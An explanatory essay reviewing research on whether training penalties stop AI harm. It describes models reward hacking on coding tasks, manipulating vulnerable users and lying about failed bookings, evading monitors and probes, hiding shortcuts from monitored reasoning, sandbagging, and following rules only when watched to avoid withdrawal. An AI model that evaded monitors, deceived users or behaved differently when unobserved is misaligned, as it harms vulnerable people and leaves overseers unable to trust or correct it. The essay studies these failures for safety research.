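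In a second experiment, the models practised on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. On one test, whose tasks were impossible to pass without cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, and on another test monitors caught fewer of their cheats. Spending about a quarter of the training on exercises about the constitution made no difference. These exercises were single questions, some of them about not gaming a measure, and what the models learned from them did not carry over to long programming tasks.

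Some of the character survived. On short written tasks unlike the programming exercises, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original. The training on disguised requests barely increased their lying, but it did increase the original's. Their taste in cheese mostly lasted, but their preference for America often faded, even when nothing in the later training opposed it. When tested as office agents, all the models took harmful actions more often after learning to answer disguised requests. The reasons given for the rules made little difference to any of these results.

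The study covers one fairly small model, with a single run of character training for each constitution. The opposing training was also deliberately extreme, since half of the prompts in the first experiment used the disguise and every programming task in the second allowed cheating. Other work reviewed in the paper found that good character largely persists when later training does not reward its opposite. But a developer may reward harm by accident if a grader gives high scores for results that the model can reach more easily by hurting someone.

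## Do penalties protect vulnerable users of chatbots?

A developer can accidentally reward a chatbot for harming users when those same users rate its replies. Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers have good reasons to train on these ratings. They are free, they show what each user likes, and satisfied users come back. But someone with a gambling problem may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages the next bet, and a penalty meant to protect this person has to outweigh the reward from that rating.

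Suppose 100 users ask whether to keep gambling. Two are easily swayed. They rate encouragement at 9 out of 10 and a warning at 5, while the other 98 rate encouragement at 2 and a warning at 8.

| Chatbot's policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Warns everyone | 7.94 |
| Encourages the two and warns the rest | 8.02 |

The chatbot scores best by encouraging only the two users who are easily swayed. If it can tell these two from the other 98, the good judgement of the others does not protect them.

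### Singling out the easily swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this policy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the model to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second.

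They used four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** Users describe a problem such as drinking, theft or violence, and want approval for giving in to it.
- **Booking help.** The chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails. The user cannot see the failure.
- **Advice on actions.** Users are unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they do it, the simulation gives them a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
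- **Political questions.** Users reveal their own views in the way they ask.

Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It encouraged addictions, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for them. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her how to keep anyone from noticing.

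In these runs, every user rewarded such replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing easily swayed users with independent ones. Each conversation included notes on the user's character, which described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were easily swayed, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while treating the rest well.

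The model could learn whom to target even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one version, the easily swayed users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes, perhaps because the word "gullible" in those notes had made it more careful. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with easily swayed users and 20% of conversations with the others.

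Even this few users could have this effect, whereas the simulated mouse in the earlier maze experiments ignored unusual mazes when they were rare. The method of choosing examples may explain the difference. If 2% of users are easily swayed, a round of 160 conversations will include about three with such users. If all three get top ratings, they make up almost a third of the ten good examples.

Standard tests would have missed the problem because they do not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for flattery and toxic language, and the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were easily swayed, the scores did not differ.

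### Three attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety data, good and bad answers from two public collections. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the models' scores on the published tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

Next, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation before training and discard the harmful ones. One version of the judge had a general instruction to look for harm, another had a set of written principles, and a third scored harm from 1 to 5 and discarded anything above 2. Discarding a conversation removes its reward but adds no penalty, so in a further version they kept the harmful conversations and used them as negative examples, which amounts to an act penalty.

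Both approaches often reduced harm, but neither worked reliably. The finer harm score and the negative examples each had advantages, but the gains were not additive when the researchers combined the two.

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In the other two settings, the judge often failed to recognise the harm. The booking model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers had told the judge that users could not see errors and that hiding an error was deceptive, but this made little difference.

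A penalty can lead an agent to stop lying and talk users out of their plans instead of being honest. Suppose a user rates an honest report of the error 3, a lie 9, and a reply that talks them out of the trip 6. The judge catches 90% of the lies but only 10% of the attempts to talk users out of a trip. With a penalty of 10, lying is worth 0 on average, talking the user out of the trip is worth 5, and honesty is worth 3. Honesty becomes the best choice only when the penalty exceeds 30. If the judge also wrongly flags 10% of honest replies, no penalty is large enough, because it lowers the average value of honesty and of talking the user out of the trip by the same amount.

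These experiments had no real users, and some settings were artificial, since real booking tools do not always fail. The researchers wanted to know whether such behaviour could emerge, not how often it does. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

### Larger models and real users

Larger models can be safer or more harmful, depending on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, leaving out the booking task. Half the users were easily swayed. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others. This gap tended to shrink with model size in therapy talk (rank correlation −0.84) but grow in advice on actions (+0.81) and political questions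 (+0.72).

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the difference to what the models knew about their role and their users. In therapy talk, the instructions made the model a therapist and described the vulnerable users as easily persuaded. In the advice setting, the model was a helpful chatbot, and only a user's approval-seeking tone revealed who was vulnerable. When the researchers gave the advice chatbot a therapist's role, larger models were no longer more harmful. When they also told the model who was vulnerable and removed the differences in tone, the results came close to those for therapy talk. Larger models apparently responded better to a plain warning, but were also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

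In therapy conversations, the protection came from earlier safety training. Two models with about 7 billion parameters but no such training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The training method also mattered. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training was unlikely to reinforce a harmful reply that the model almost never wrote. Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated conversations from a much larger pool, so one rare harmful reply could become a training example. But the protection did not always last. A model with 4 billion parameters showed no sign of targeting vulnerable users for the first half of its training, then ended up worse than the two smaller models in its family.

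The simulated users tended to give lower ratings when the model urged caution or refused, and in the two advice settings also when it suggested seeing a professional. Even if a designer penalized harmful encouragement, the users' ratings would therefore still penalize some of the replies most likely to protect them. However, asking the user questions raised the ratings in both advice settings, so a model could also please these users safely. The models in this study were older and much smaller than today's leading models.

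OpenAI met a milder form of the problem with real users in April 2025, when an update, which it later withdrew, made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

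OpenAI also looks at average ratings when it tries out a new model on a small group of users before launch. Such an average would be unlikely to reveal harm to a few people. In the gambling example, singling out two users improved the average rating by only 0.08.

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude also suggest that people sometimes like conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could undermine a user's grasp of reality, values or control over their own actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were still above average where there were signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted, but well below average where the distortion had affected users' value judgements or actions. Perhaps people notice the harm more readily once they have acted on it. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody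 knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

The danger is greatest for someone who is losing touch with reality. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes reports of users who said they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, while the chatbot kept confirming their interpretation. Family members who read the conversations afterwards said the users had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence for that interpretation.

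### Penalising the question that was never asked

A chatbot can also fail a vulnerable person by omission, for example by never asking someone who cannot sleep whether they have thought about suicide. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) penalised such omissions directly. Intake is the interview in which a clinician takes a new patient's history, considers possible diagnoses and decides how urgently the patient needs care.

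The researchers, many of them at Google, trained a small model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on interviews with simulated patients. Each patient had a file of facts, some of which came out only if the interviewer built trust or asked the right question. The patient's mood and honesty could change from one turn to the next. Another model graded the finished interview:

R = 3C − F₁ − F₂ − E.

C is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the interview, including the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the rapport with the patient. E covers technical errors and interviews that run too long. F₁ and F₂ are penalties, and within each group only the largest one counts:

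| Group | Failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | Recommending an unsafe treatment | 3.0 |
| F₁ | Inventing facts | 2.0 |
| F₁ | Settling on a diagnosis too early | 2.0 |
| F₁ | Giving treatment instructions before finishing the assessment | 2.0 |
| F₂ | Missing a warning sign | 2.0 |
| F₂ | Agreeing to an inappropriate request | 2.0 |
| F₂ | Missing a critical question | 1.5 |
| F₂ | Underrating the severity of the case | 1.5 |

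Suppose a patient complains of insomnia and hides a plan to take an overdose:

| Interview | Quality score | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and warm, but never asks about suicide | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Less polished, but discovers the plan and sends the patient to emergency care | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ends straight after the greeting | 0 | −2 and −2 | −4 |

This signal avoids the inaction trap because doing nothing gives the lowest total. The designers could penalise omissions because the grader had the patient's file, which showed what the interviewer should have found. No such file exists for a real person who starts talking to a chatbot. Also, because only the largest penalty counts, a model that has already missed a warning sign loses nothing more by underrating the severity of the case.

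Training reduced every kind of failure that the researchers reported from their simulated tests:

| Failure | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 127 intake interviews | 46.5% | 3.1% |
| Missing at least one critical question | 127 intake interviews | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Recommending an unsafe treatment | 256 deliberately difficult cases | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missing a warning sign | 256 deliberately difficult cases | 10.9% | 6.2% |
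| Underrating an acute danger | 256 deliberately difficult cases | 30.5% | 12.9% |

Harmful acts fell much more than omissions. Invented facts fell by about 93% and unsafe treatments by about 87%, while missed questions fell by only 37% and missed warning signs by 43%. The comparison is rough because the failures differ in difficulty and some were rare to begin with. Still, a model can avoid giving unsafe advice by leaving it out, whereas to ask the right question it must first work out what that question is. Deliberately difficult cases made up only 2% of the training mix, so the model had little practice with patients who hid a crisis.

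The model also improved with human partners. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients and talked to versions of the model from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts and scored the trained model higher in 46 of 60 pairs. The psychiatrists who played patients also rated it more empathetic, at 3.39 out of 5 compared with 2.89. Its typical interview lasted 60 turns, compared with 8 before training, so the penalties evidently did not make it evasive.

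The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the penalties, because the researchers did not train a version without them. The percentages for the difficult cases also come from an automated grader of the same model family as the grader used in training. When a model from OpenAI graded the 127 intake interviews, the trained model's advantage in overall score fell from 0.270 to 0.165. The improvement also looked larger with simulated patients than when psychiatrists played the patients and graded the results, and no real patients took part in the study.

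After training, the model still underrated the danger in 33 of the 256 difficult cases, typically when a patient hid a crisis behind physical complaints. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's output can block a dangerous prescription but cannot catch this kind of failure, because when the model fails to ask a question, there is no harmful text to block. They propose a checklist that keeps the interview open until the model has asked every required safety question, a separate monitor that looks for missed warning signs, and a clinician who checks the result. They also warn that a model rewarded for getting reserved patients to open up might learn to manipulate them.

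### Writing new penalties during training

Schmidgall and colleagues fixed their penalties before training began, so the list could not include habits that appeared only later. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, from the health company Sword Health, describes the counselling model that kept saying "Okay". The company's researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply, using 10,000 samples from real conversations. A reward model based on psychologists' preferences scored each reply.

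Every five training steps, another language model read 32 recent replies along with their scores. It looked for bad habits in the high-scoring ones and could add one new penalty to the list. A judge then checked every reply against the current list:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

The program removed a penalty once the judge stopped finding that habit in new replies. All this happened in the background, so training did not have to stop.

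The researchers tested the model on MindEval, a set of simulated counselling conversations that a separate model grades from 1 to 6:

| Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Reward model and evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |

Without the penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the counselling got worse. By the end of training, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the bad habits, and replies averaged more than four. With the penalties, they averaged fewer than two. Two other graders confirmed that the model trained with penalties was better by the end.

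The researchers also tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply had none of the bad habits, then used the revised reward model to train a new counselling model. The new model again learned to raise its score while its counselling got worse, mostly through new habits. Correcting the known problems did not prevent others, which supports the researchers' case for looking for problems throughout training.

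The 20 penalties in the main counselling run covered habits such as asking several questions at once, lecturing patients about how a technique works, and telling patients what they had realised before they said it themselves. None concerned a missed suicide risk or dangerous advice. The penalised habits can make counselling worse, and the model trained with penalties scored higher for ethical conduct (4.32 against 3.98), but the largest gain was in how natural the replies sounded.

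The search procedure would also be poor at finding harm to a small group. It drew replies from 16 conversations at a time and proposed a penalty only if a habit appeared in at least two of those conversations. If 2% of patients were easily swayed, a random sample of 16 conversations would include at least two of them only about 4% of the time, or once or twice in the 40 checks of a full run. Even then, the other model would have to identify what the two conversations had in common. A designer could improve the odds by deliberately sampling conversations with vulnerable people.

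### Turning away people in distress

The model trained for intake interviews became more engaged, but a model that learns to avoid harmful answers may also learn to abstain, which can itself harm someone in distress. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight language models over 3,000 social media posts, most of them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the collection of posts, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28%, Llama-3.1-8B 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini 3% to 7%. The other five models rarely did so.

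A reply can be bad even if it isn't a refusal. Goel and colleagues had another model check each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring what the person had said, giving false information or agreeing with a harmful belief. In the largest collection, from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, between 18% and 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model.

The refusals seem to come partly from the models' training to reject harmful requests. To test this, the researchers compared a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it read harmful and harmless instructions that had nothing to do with suicide. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction d:

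d = average activity for harmful instructions − average activity for harmless instructions.

In Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, activity along this direction predicted which posts about suicide the model would refuse. The researchers then removed it. If h is the activity at some point in the network and u is d scaled to length 1, they replaced h with

h − (h · u)u.

This leaves everything in h except the part that lies along d. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on a set of Reddit posts that included all those the model had refused, and separately gave the unaltered model a protocol written with clinicians:

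| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused or deflected | Mentioned suicide or self-harm risk | Had at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Given the clinicians' protocol | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals but made the replies worse. Removing a random direction had little effect on refusals or reply quality. The protocol reduced both refusals and faults because it included instructions for a good reply, such as how to acknowledge what the person had said, ask whether they were safe and direct them to suitable support, with different instructions for different levels of danger.

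Labelling the posts worked less well. The labels on Reddit posts listed themes such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. With these labels, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of refusing or deflecting fell from 12.9% to 1.2% across the full Reddit collection, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Gemma-3-27B ignored fewer people on X (formerly Twitter) when told that a post concerned self-harm, but the share of its replies with false or unsuitable information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some of these replies recommended irrelevant services or an unnecessary emergency response.

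A penalty for refusing, like removing the direction, could get the model to reply, but the reply might still be harmful. The protocol produced better replies without further training, so the models could already write them. The experiments do not show that penalties caused the refusals, since developers use several methods to train models to reject harmful requests. The experiments also covered single posts, not longer conversations, and an AI judge cannot determine whether a reply would have helped the person who wrote the post.

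The wording of a refusal matters too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) warns that refusing on moral grounds may deepen the distress of people who have thoughts of suicide or self-harm, because they may already feel ashamed. In 2024, models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 they did so in at most 4%.

A chatbot should still refuse some requests, such as when someone asks which pills would kill them, but Goel and colleagues argue that it can do so while responding to the person's distress. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested this idea with instructions that tell a model to acknowledge the need behind a request, explain why it cannot fully comply and suggest something constructive. These instructions improved the rated quality of refusals by 28.1% over a general instruction, and the model continued to refuse unsafe requests.

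## Does the agent learn not to harm, or not to be caught?

When a judge penalised the booking chatbot for lying, the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead, and the judge usually missed it. A penalty can only follow harm that a person or program has detected. Suppose an agent gains g by causing a harm, a monitor detects the harm with probability d, and each detection costs the agent H. On average, causing the harm is worth

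g − dH,

so the penalty deters the agent only if dH is greater than g. On the fifteen squares, any penalty above 1.54 made the robot go around the child. If a sensor notices only half of all collisions, the penalty has to exceed 3.08, and if it notices one in ten, 15.4.

A larger penalty can make up for a poor monitor as long as d stays the same, but some agents can lower d. Suppose a delivery robot saves time worth 4 points by pushing past pedestrians instead of waiting, and injures one person on each trip when it does this. Cameras record 80% of these injuries on the main street and 10% in an alley, but the robot loses 1 point by taking the alley.

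| Penalty H | Waits | Pushes on the main street | Pushes in the alley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 25 | 0 | −16 | 0.5 |
| 35 | 0 | −24 | −0.5 |

Raising the penalty between about 1.4 and 30 doesn't prevent any injuries. The robot injures people in the alley, and recorded injuries fall from 80 to 10 per hundred trips, so a designer who saw only the recordings would think the penalty was working. If the camera didn't cover the alley, no penalty would be large enough to stop the robot from injuring people there. The earlier proof that a larger penalty cannot increase the number of penalised events still holds, but only recorded injuries are penalised here, so unrecorded injuries can increase.

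False alarms weaken the penalty further, as in the booking example. If the monitor also penalises harmless behaviour with probability f, the penalty deters harm only if (d − f)H is greater than g.

### The prisoner and the open gate

Steven Byrnes argued in July 2025 that almost every reward in the research literature has this problem. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions or on the state of the world. Under such a reward, an agent that steals unnoticed gets the same score as one that doesn't steal. Since no overseer catches everything, training reinforces "follow rules" less consistently than "follow rules unless we can get away with it", and Byrnes expects a capable agent to end up with the second motive.

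Developers can set up tempting opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and penalise an agent that takes them. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check but doubts that they change what the agent wants. He imagines a prisoner who tries to escape several times and is harshly punished each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead, the front door open, and a bus waiting to take the prisoners to a country that won't send them back. Byrnes finds it absurd to think the man would stay in the empty prison until the police arrived. The punishments taught him which kinds of attempt fail, but he still wants to escape.

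Training might favour a rule with no exception for undetected violations, because that rule is simpler. Byrnes replies that agents already learn exceptions when these help to predict the reward, for example that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts unless they have turned blue.

He argues that the agent would want to break the rules if it were confident of getting away with it, but leaves open whether it will ever be that confident. His claim is mainly about future systems that plan ahead as people do. It covers language models only if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning, and today's chatbots get most of theirs from their initial training on text.

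The prisoner, however, wanted his freedom before anyone punished him. The robot on the fifteen squares drives through the child's square only because that route is shorter. If the detour were equally short, g would be zero and even an unreliable penalty would be enough. The analogy therefore fits best where harming someone helps the agent get something it is already pursuing.

### Objections and replies

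One reader of Byrnes's essay objected that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which is a much lower standard than perfection. The camera example supports this, because the robot profits from the camera's errors only because they follow a pattern. If the camera instead missed one injury in five at random everywhere, the robot could not choose the unrecorded ones, and any penalty above 5 would deter it.

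Byrnes grants that AI assistants about as capable as the agent might keep its dishonesty from growing. But he argues that they would still miss some violations, so the agent would still learn to want not to get caught. This defends his claim about the agent's motives, but a designer who wants to protect pedestrians might settle for an agent that never finds a chance to harm them undetected, although that protection would last only as long as the oversight did.

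The same reader pointed out that training rewards cover short periods. If each task lasts an hour, a deception that benefits the agent only next year gets no reward, so training gives the agent no reason to learn it. Byrnes replied that people make plans reaching far beyond their own experience, such as his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. He agreed, though, that this reply was secondary and would not by itself justify a confident conclusion. He mainly objected that rewarding only short-term results would make agents less capable.

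A designer could also reward or penalise what happens inside the agent. Byrnes thinks human social instincts work partly this way, responding to thoughts as well as actions. A reader objected that an agent could also fake the internal signs of sincerity without being caught. Byrnes partly agreed, and he has yet to explain which rewards of this kind his argument would not apply to.

How far the argument applies to an agent depends on what the agent can do. To learn to exploit a blind spot it meets in training, an agent only has to cause undetected harm now and then and pick up on what those occasions have in common. If it never causes such harm, there is nothing to reinforce. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation, where a trait associated with high reward could not spread if no available action displayed it. Byrnes's prisoner does something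 harder when he recognises an opportunity unlike any he has had before and understands what it means before he acts. An agent would need foresight and a good understanding of its overseers to do the same. Most experiments so far test only the simpler ability to exploit blind spots met in training.

### Monitors with blind spots

Very small models can exploit a monitor's blind spot. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor recognised. Before this training, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts. When trained with a penalty for detected cheating, it stopped using the method the monitor recognised, so anyone relying on the monitor might have concluded that it never cheated, but it cheated in another way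 on about 26% of attempts. The result was similar for every penalty size they tried, as the formula predicts when d is zero.

In a simpler test, a model with only 135 million parameters answered questions such as what colour a banana is. It could earn an undeserved bonus by adding any of four filler words, but the monitor could detect only three of them. When the model was penalised for using those three, it settled on the fourth. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail in this way, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice.

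Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied more realistic monitors. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems. It earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran, and it could also pass by tampering with the tests. To see how far accuracy alone would go, they first simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, they calculated that cheating was worth 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. A penalty of 3 points gives exactly these figures, so the calculation can be repeated for less accurate monitors:

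| Monitor's accuracy | Value of cheating | Value of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |

Honesty has the higher expected value only if the monitor is right more than 82.5% of the time. Wong and colleagues found that the models' performance after training was in line with such expected values.

Real monitors did worse than random ones of similar or lower accuracy, because their mistakes followed patterns that the model could learn. One real monitor, the judge, was a larger language model that read each answer. When the researchers penalised whatever the judge flagged, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. In three of these runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. Three other judges that were not used in training did 30% to 34% worse on the same answers, so adding a second judge might not have helped much.

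The other monitor was a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, so the results bear directly on the proposal to penalise what happens inside an agent. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already scored wrongly. Later its internal activity also changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score. A probe trained on examples of this kind of cheating did suppress the cheating, but in new runs the model's activity still shifted away from what the probe could detect. An ordinary penalty was enough to cause this shift in a model far less capable than the agents Byrnes has in mind.

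Light penalties did not stop the cheating. Heavier penalties suppressed it more often, but under the most severe penalty, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that monitoring this reasoning can reveal cheating far more effectively than monitoring only actions and answers. According to Wong and colleagues, the same study showed that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can obscure the reasoning without stopping the cheating.

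Google has since described a case that arose by accident. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented the company's safety work on its new model. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results:

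| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about such shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of shortcuts grew as fast as the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Meanwhile, a monitor counting words registered a large improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the silence. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal.

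However, models sometimes leave a shortcut out of their reasoning even without a penalty. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on faulty rewards and had a monitor read their reasoning. The monitor flagged only 18% of the runs in which the models cheated. The paper suggests that models mainly reason about what the prompt mentions, and the prompt didn't mention the fault in the reward.

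Most models are also bad at disguising their reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced a test of whether models can follow instructions about how they reason, such as avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, but followed such instructions in their final answers 38% to 69% of the time.

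Vincent Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitors that read its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it then performs worse on hard tasks. So reading a model's reasoning may offer the most protection when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. But the test measures deliberate control, and in Google's accidental run the model may have become silent without deliberate control, because training made some words less likely.

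### With nobody watching

Even a monitor that never makes a mistake misses what happens while it is off. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when every training episode is monitored but later use is not. They first trained Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to value helping as many people as possible over time, to see rules as means to an end, and to understand how oversight works. This training included no instruction to act differently when unobserved.

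The researchers then rewarded the model for following company rules that went against users' interests, and penalised it for breaking them. In one task, the model had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. In another, it had to do a careless job for programmers who hadn't paid, and in the third it had to withhold answers on certain topics. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, it followed the rule when monitored than when not:

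| Task | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10 | 95 |
| Programming | 1 | 61 |
| Withholding answers | 18 | 43 |

When the trained model followed a rule under monitoring, its written reasoning almost always mentioned the oversight. In a typical case, it wrote that if a reviewer saw it break the rule, the company might withdraw it from service, leaving it unable to help future users.

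A control model that had not been given the goal of helping as many people as possible went through the same reinforcement learning. It developed no such gap in two of the three tasks, and a smaller one in the third that seemed to come from following the rule. Penalties therefore do not always teach a model to behave only when watched. Here they strengthened a tendency that came from an earlier goal in conflict with the rule, much as the prisoner wanted freedom before he was punished. The model also served customers better when unmonitored, because it recommended the plan they needed, so a penalty for the wrong thing can also teach a model to hide protective behaviour.

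Mitrani Hadida and colleagues chose the earlier training to lead to this behaviour. The behaviour carried over from each task to the other two, but the three tasks resemble one another, and it did not carry over to a separate test in which the model could act to avoid being replaced. Training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs of two of the tasks the gap had started to shrink by the end.

A model can also learn to misbehave when it knows somebody is grading it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but otherwise behaved about as well as the ordinary version, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that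 it would be graded and making the grader easy to see. Its good conduct elsewhere suggests that learning to cheat need not corrupt everything a model does, but the misbehavior did spread to any situation that looked like a graded task.

Cheating learned without oversight may spread to tasks with oversight. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model on examples of cheating in tasks without oversight. Its rate of successful cheating then rose from 23% to 50% on tasks where it had to evade oversight. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure.

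### Penalties that did reduce bad conduct

Some penalties have reduced bad behavior on questions that the model had not seen in training. Wong and colleagues tested this with a medical chatbot. Each patient suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The chatbot earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient who was wrong, so training encouraged it to tell patients what they wanted to hear.

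Penalising replies flagged by a judge helped somewhat. The researchers then used a more capable judge, had it flag more replies, and replaced some hard questions with easier ones. On new questions, the chatbot now agreed with wrong diagnoses no more often than a model trained without the faulty reward, and its medical answers were as accurate as before. The same changes stopped a model from inventing facts in short biographies, where the original penalty had not helped.

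The programming experiments suggest why these changes helped. All the judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy as the model adapted to them. This supports the objection that an overseer has to be hard to exploit rather than perfect. Easier problems reduce g, the gain from cheating, because honest work succeeds more often. Even without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in only 60% of runs on an easy set of problems, compared with every run on a hard set.

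An overseer weaker than the agent can sometimes succeed too. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports on a study of a model that gave wrong answers to hide its ability. When a weaker model graded its work, reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the stronger model learned to write convincing wrong answers. Training it first to imitate the weaker model's answers, and then using reinforcement learning, restored 88% to 99% of its performance. The imitation broke its habit of answering wrongly, so there were correct answers to reinforce.

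The newest models from some companies rarely cheat in outside tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from 25 scenarios designed by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other companies' models cheated at least 10% of the time. It isn't known how much penalties contributed to the low rates. Gray Swan warns that agents get many chances to cheat each day, so even a low rate adds up.

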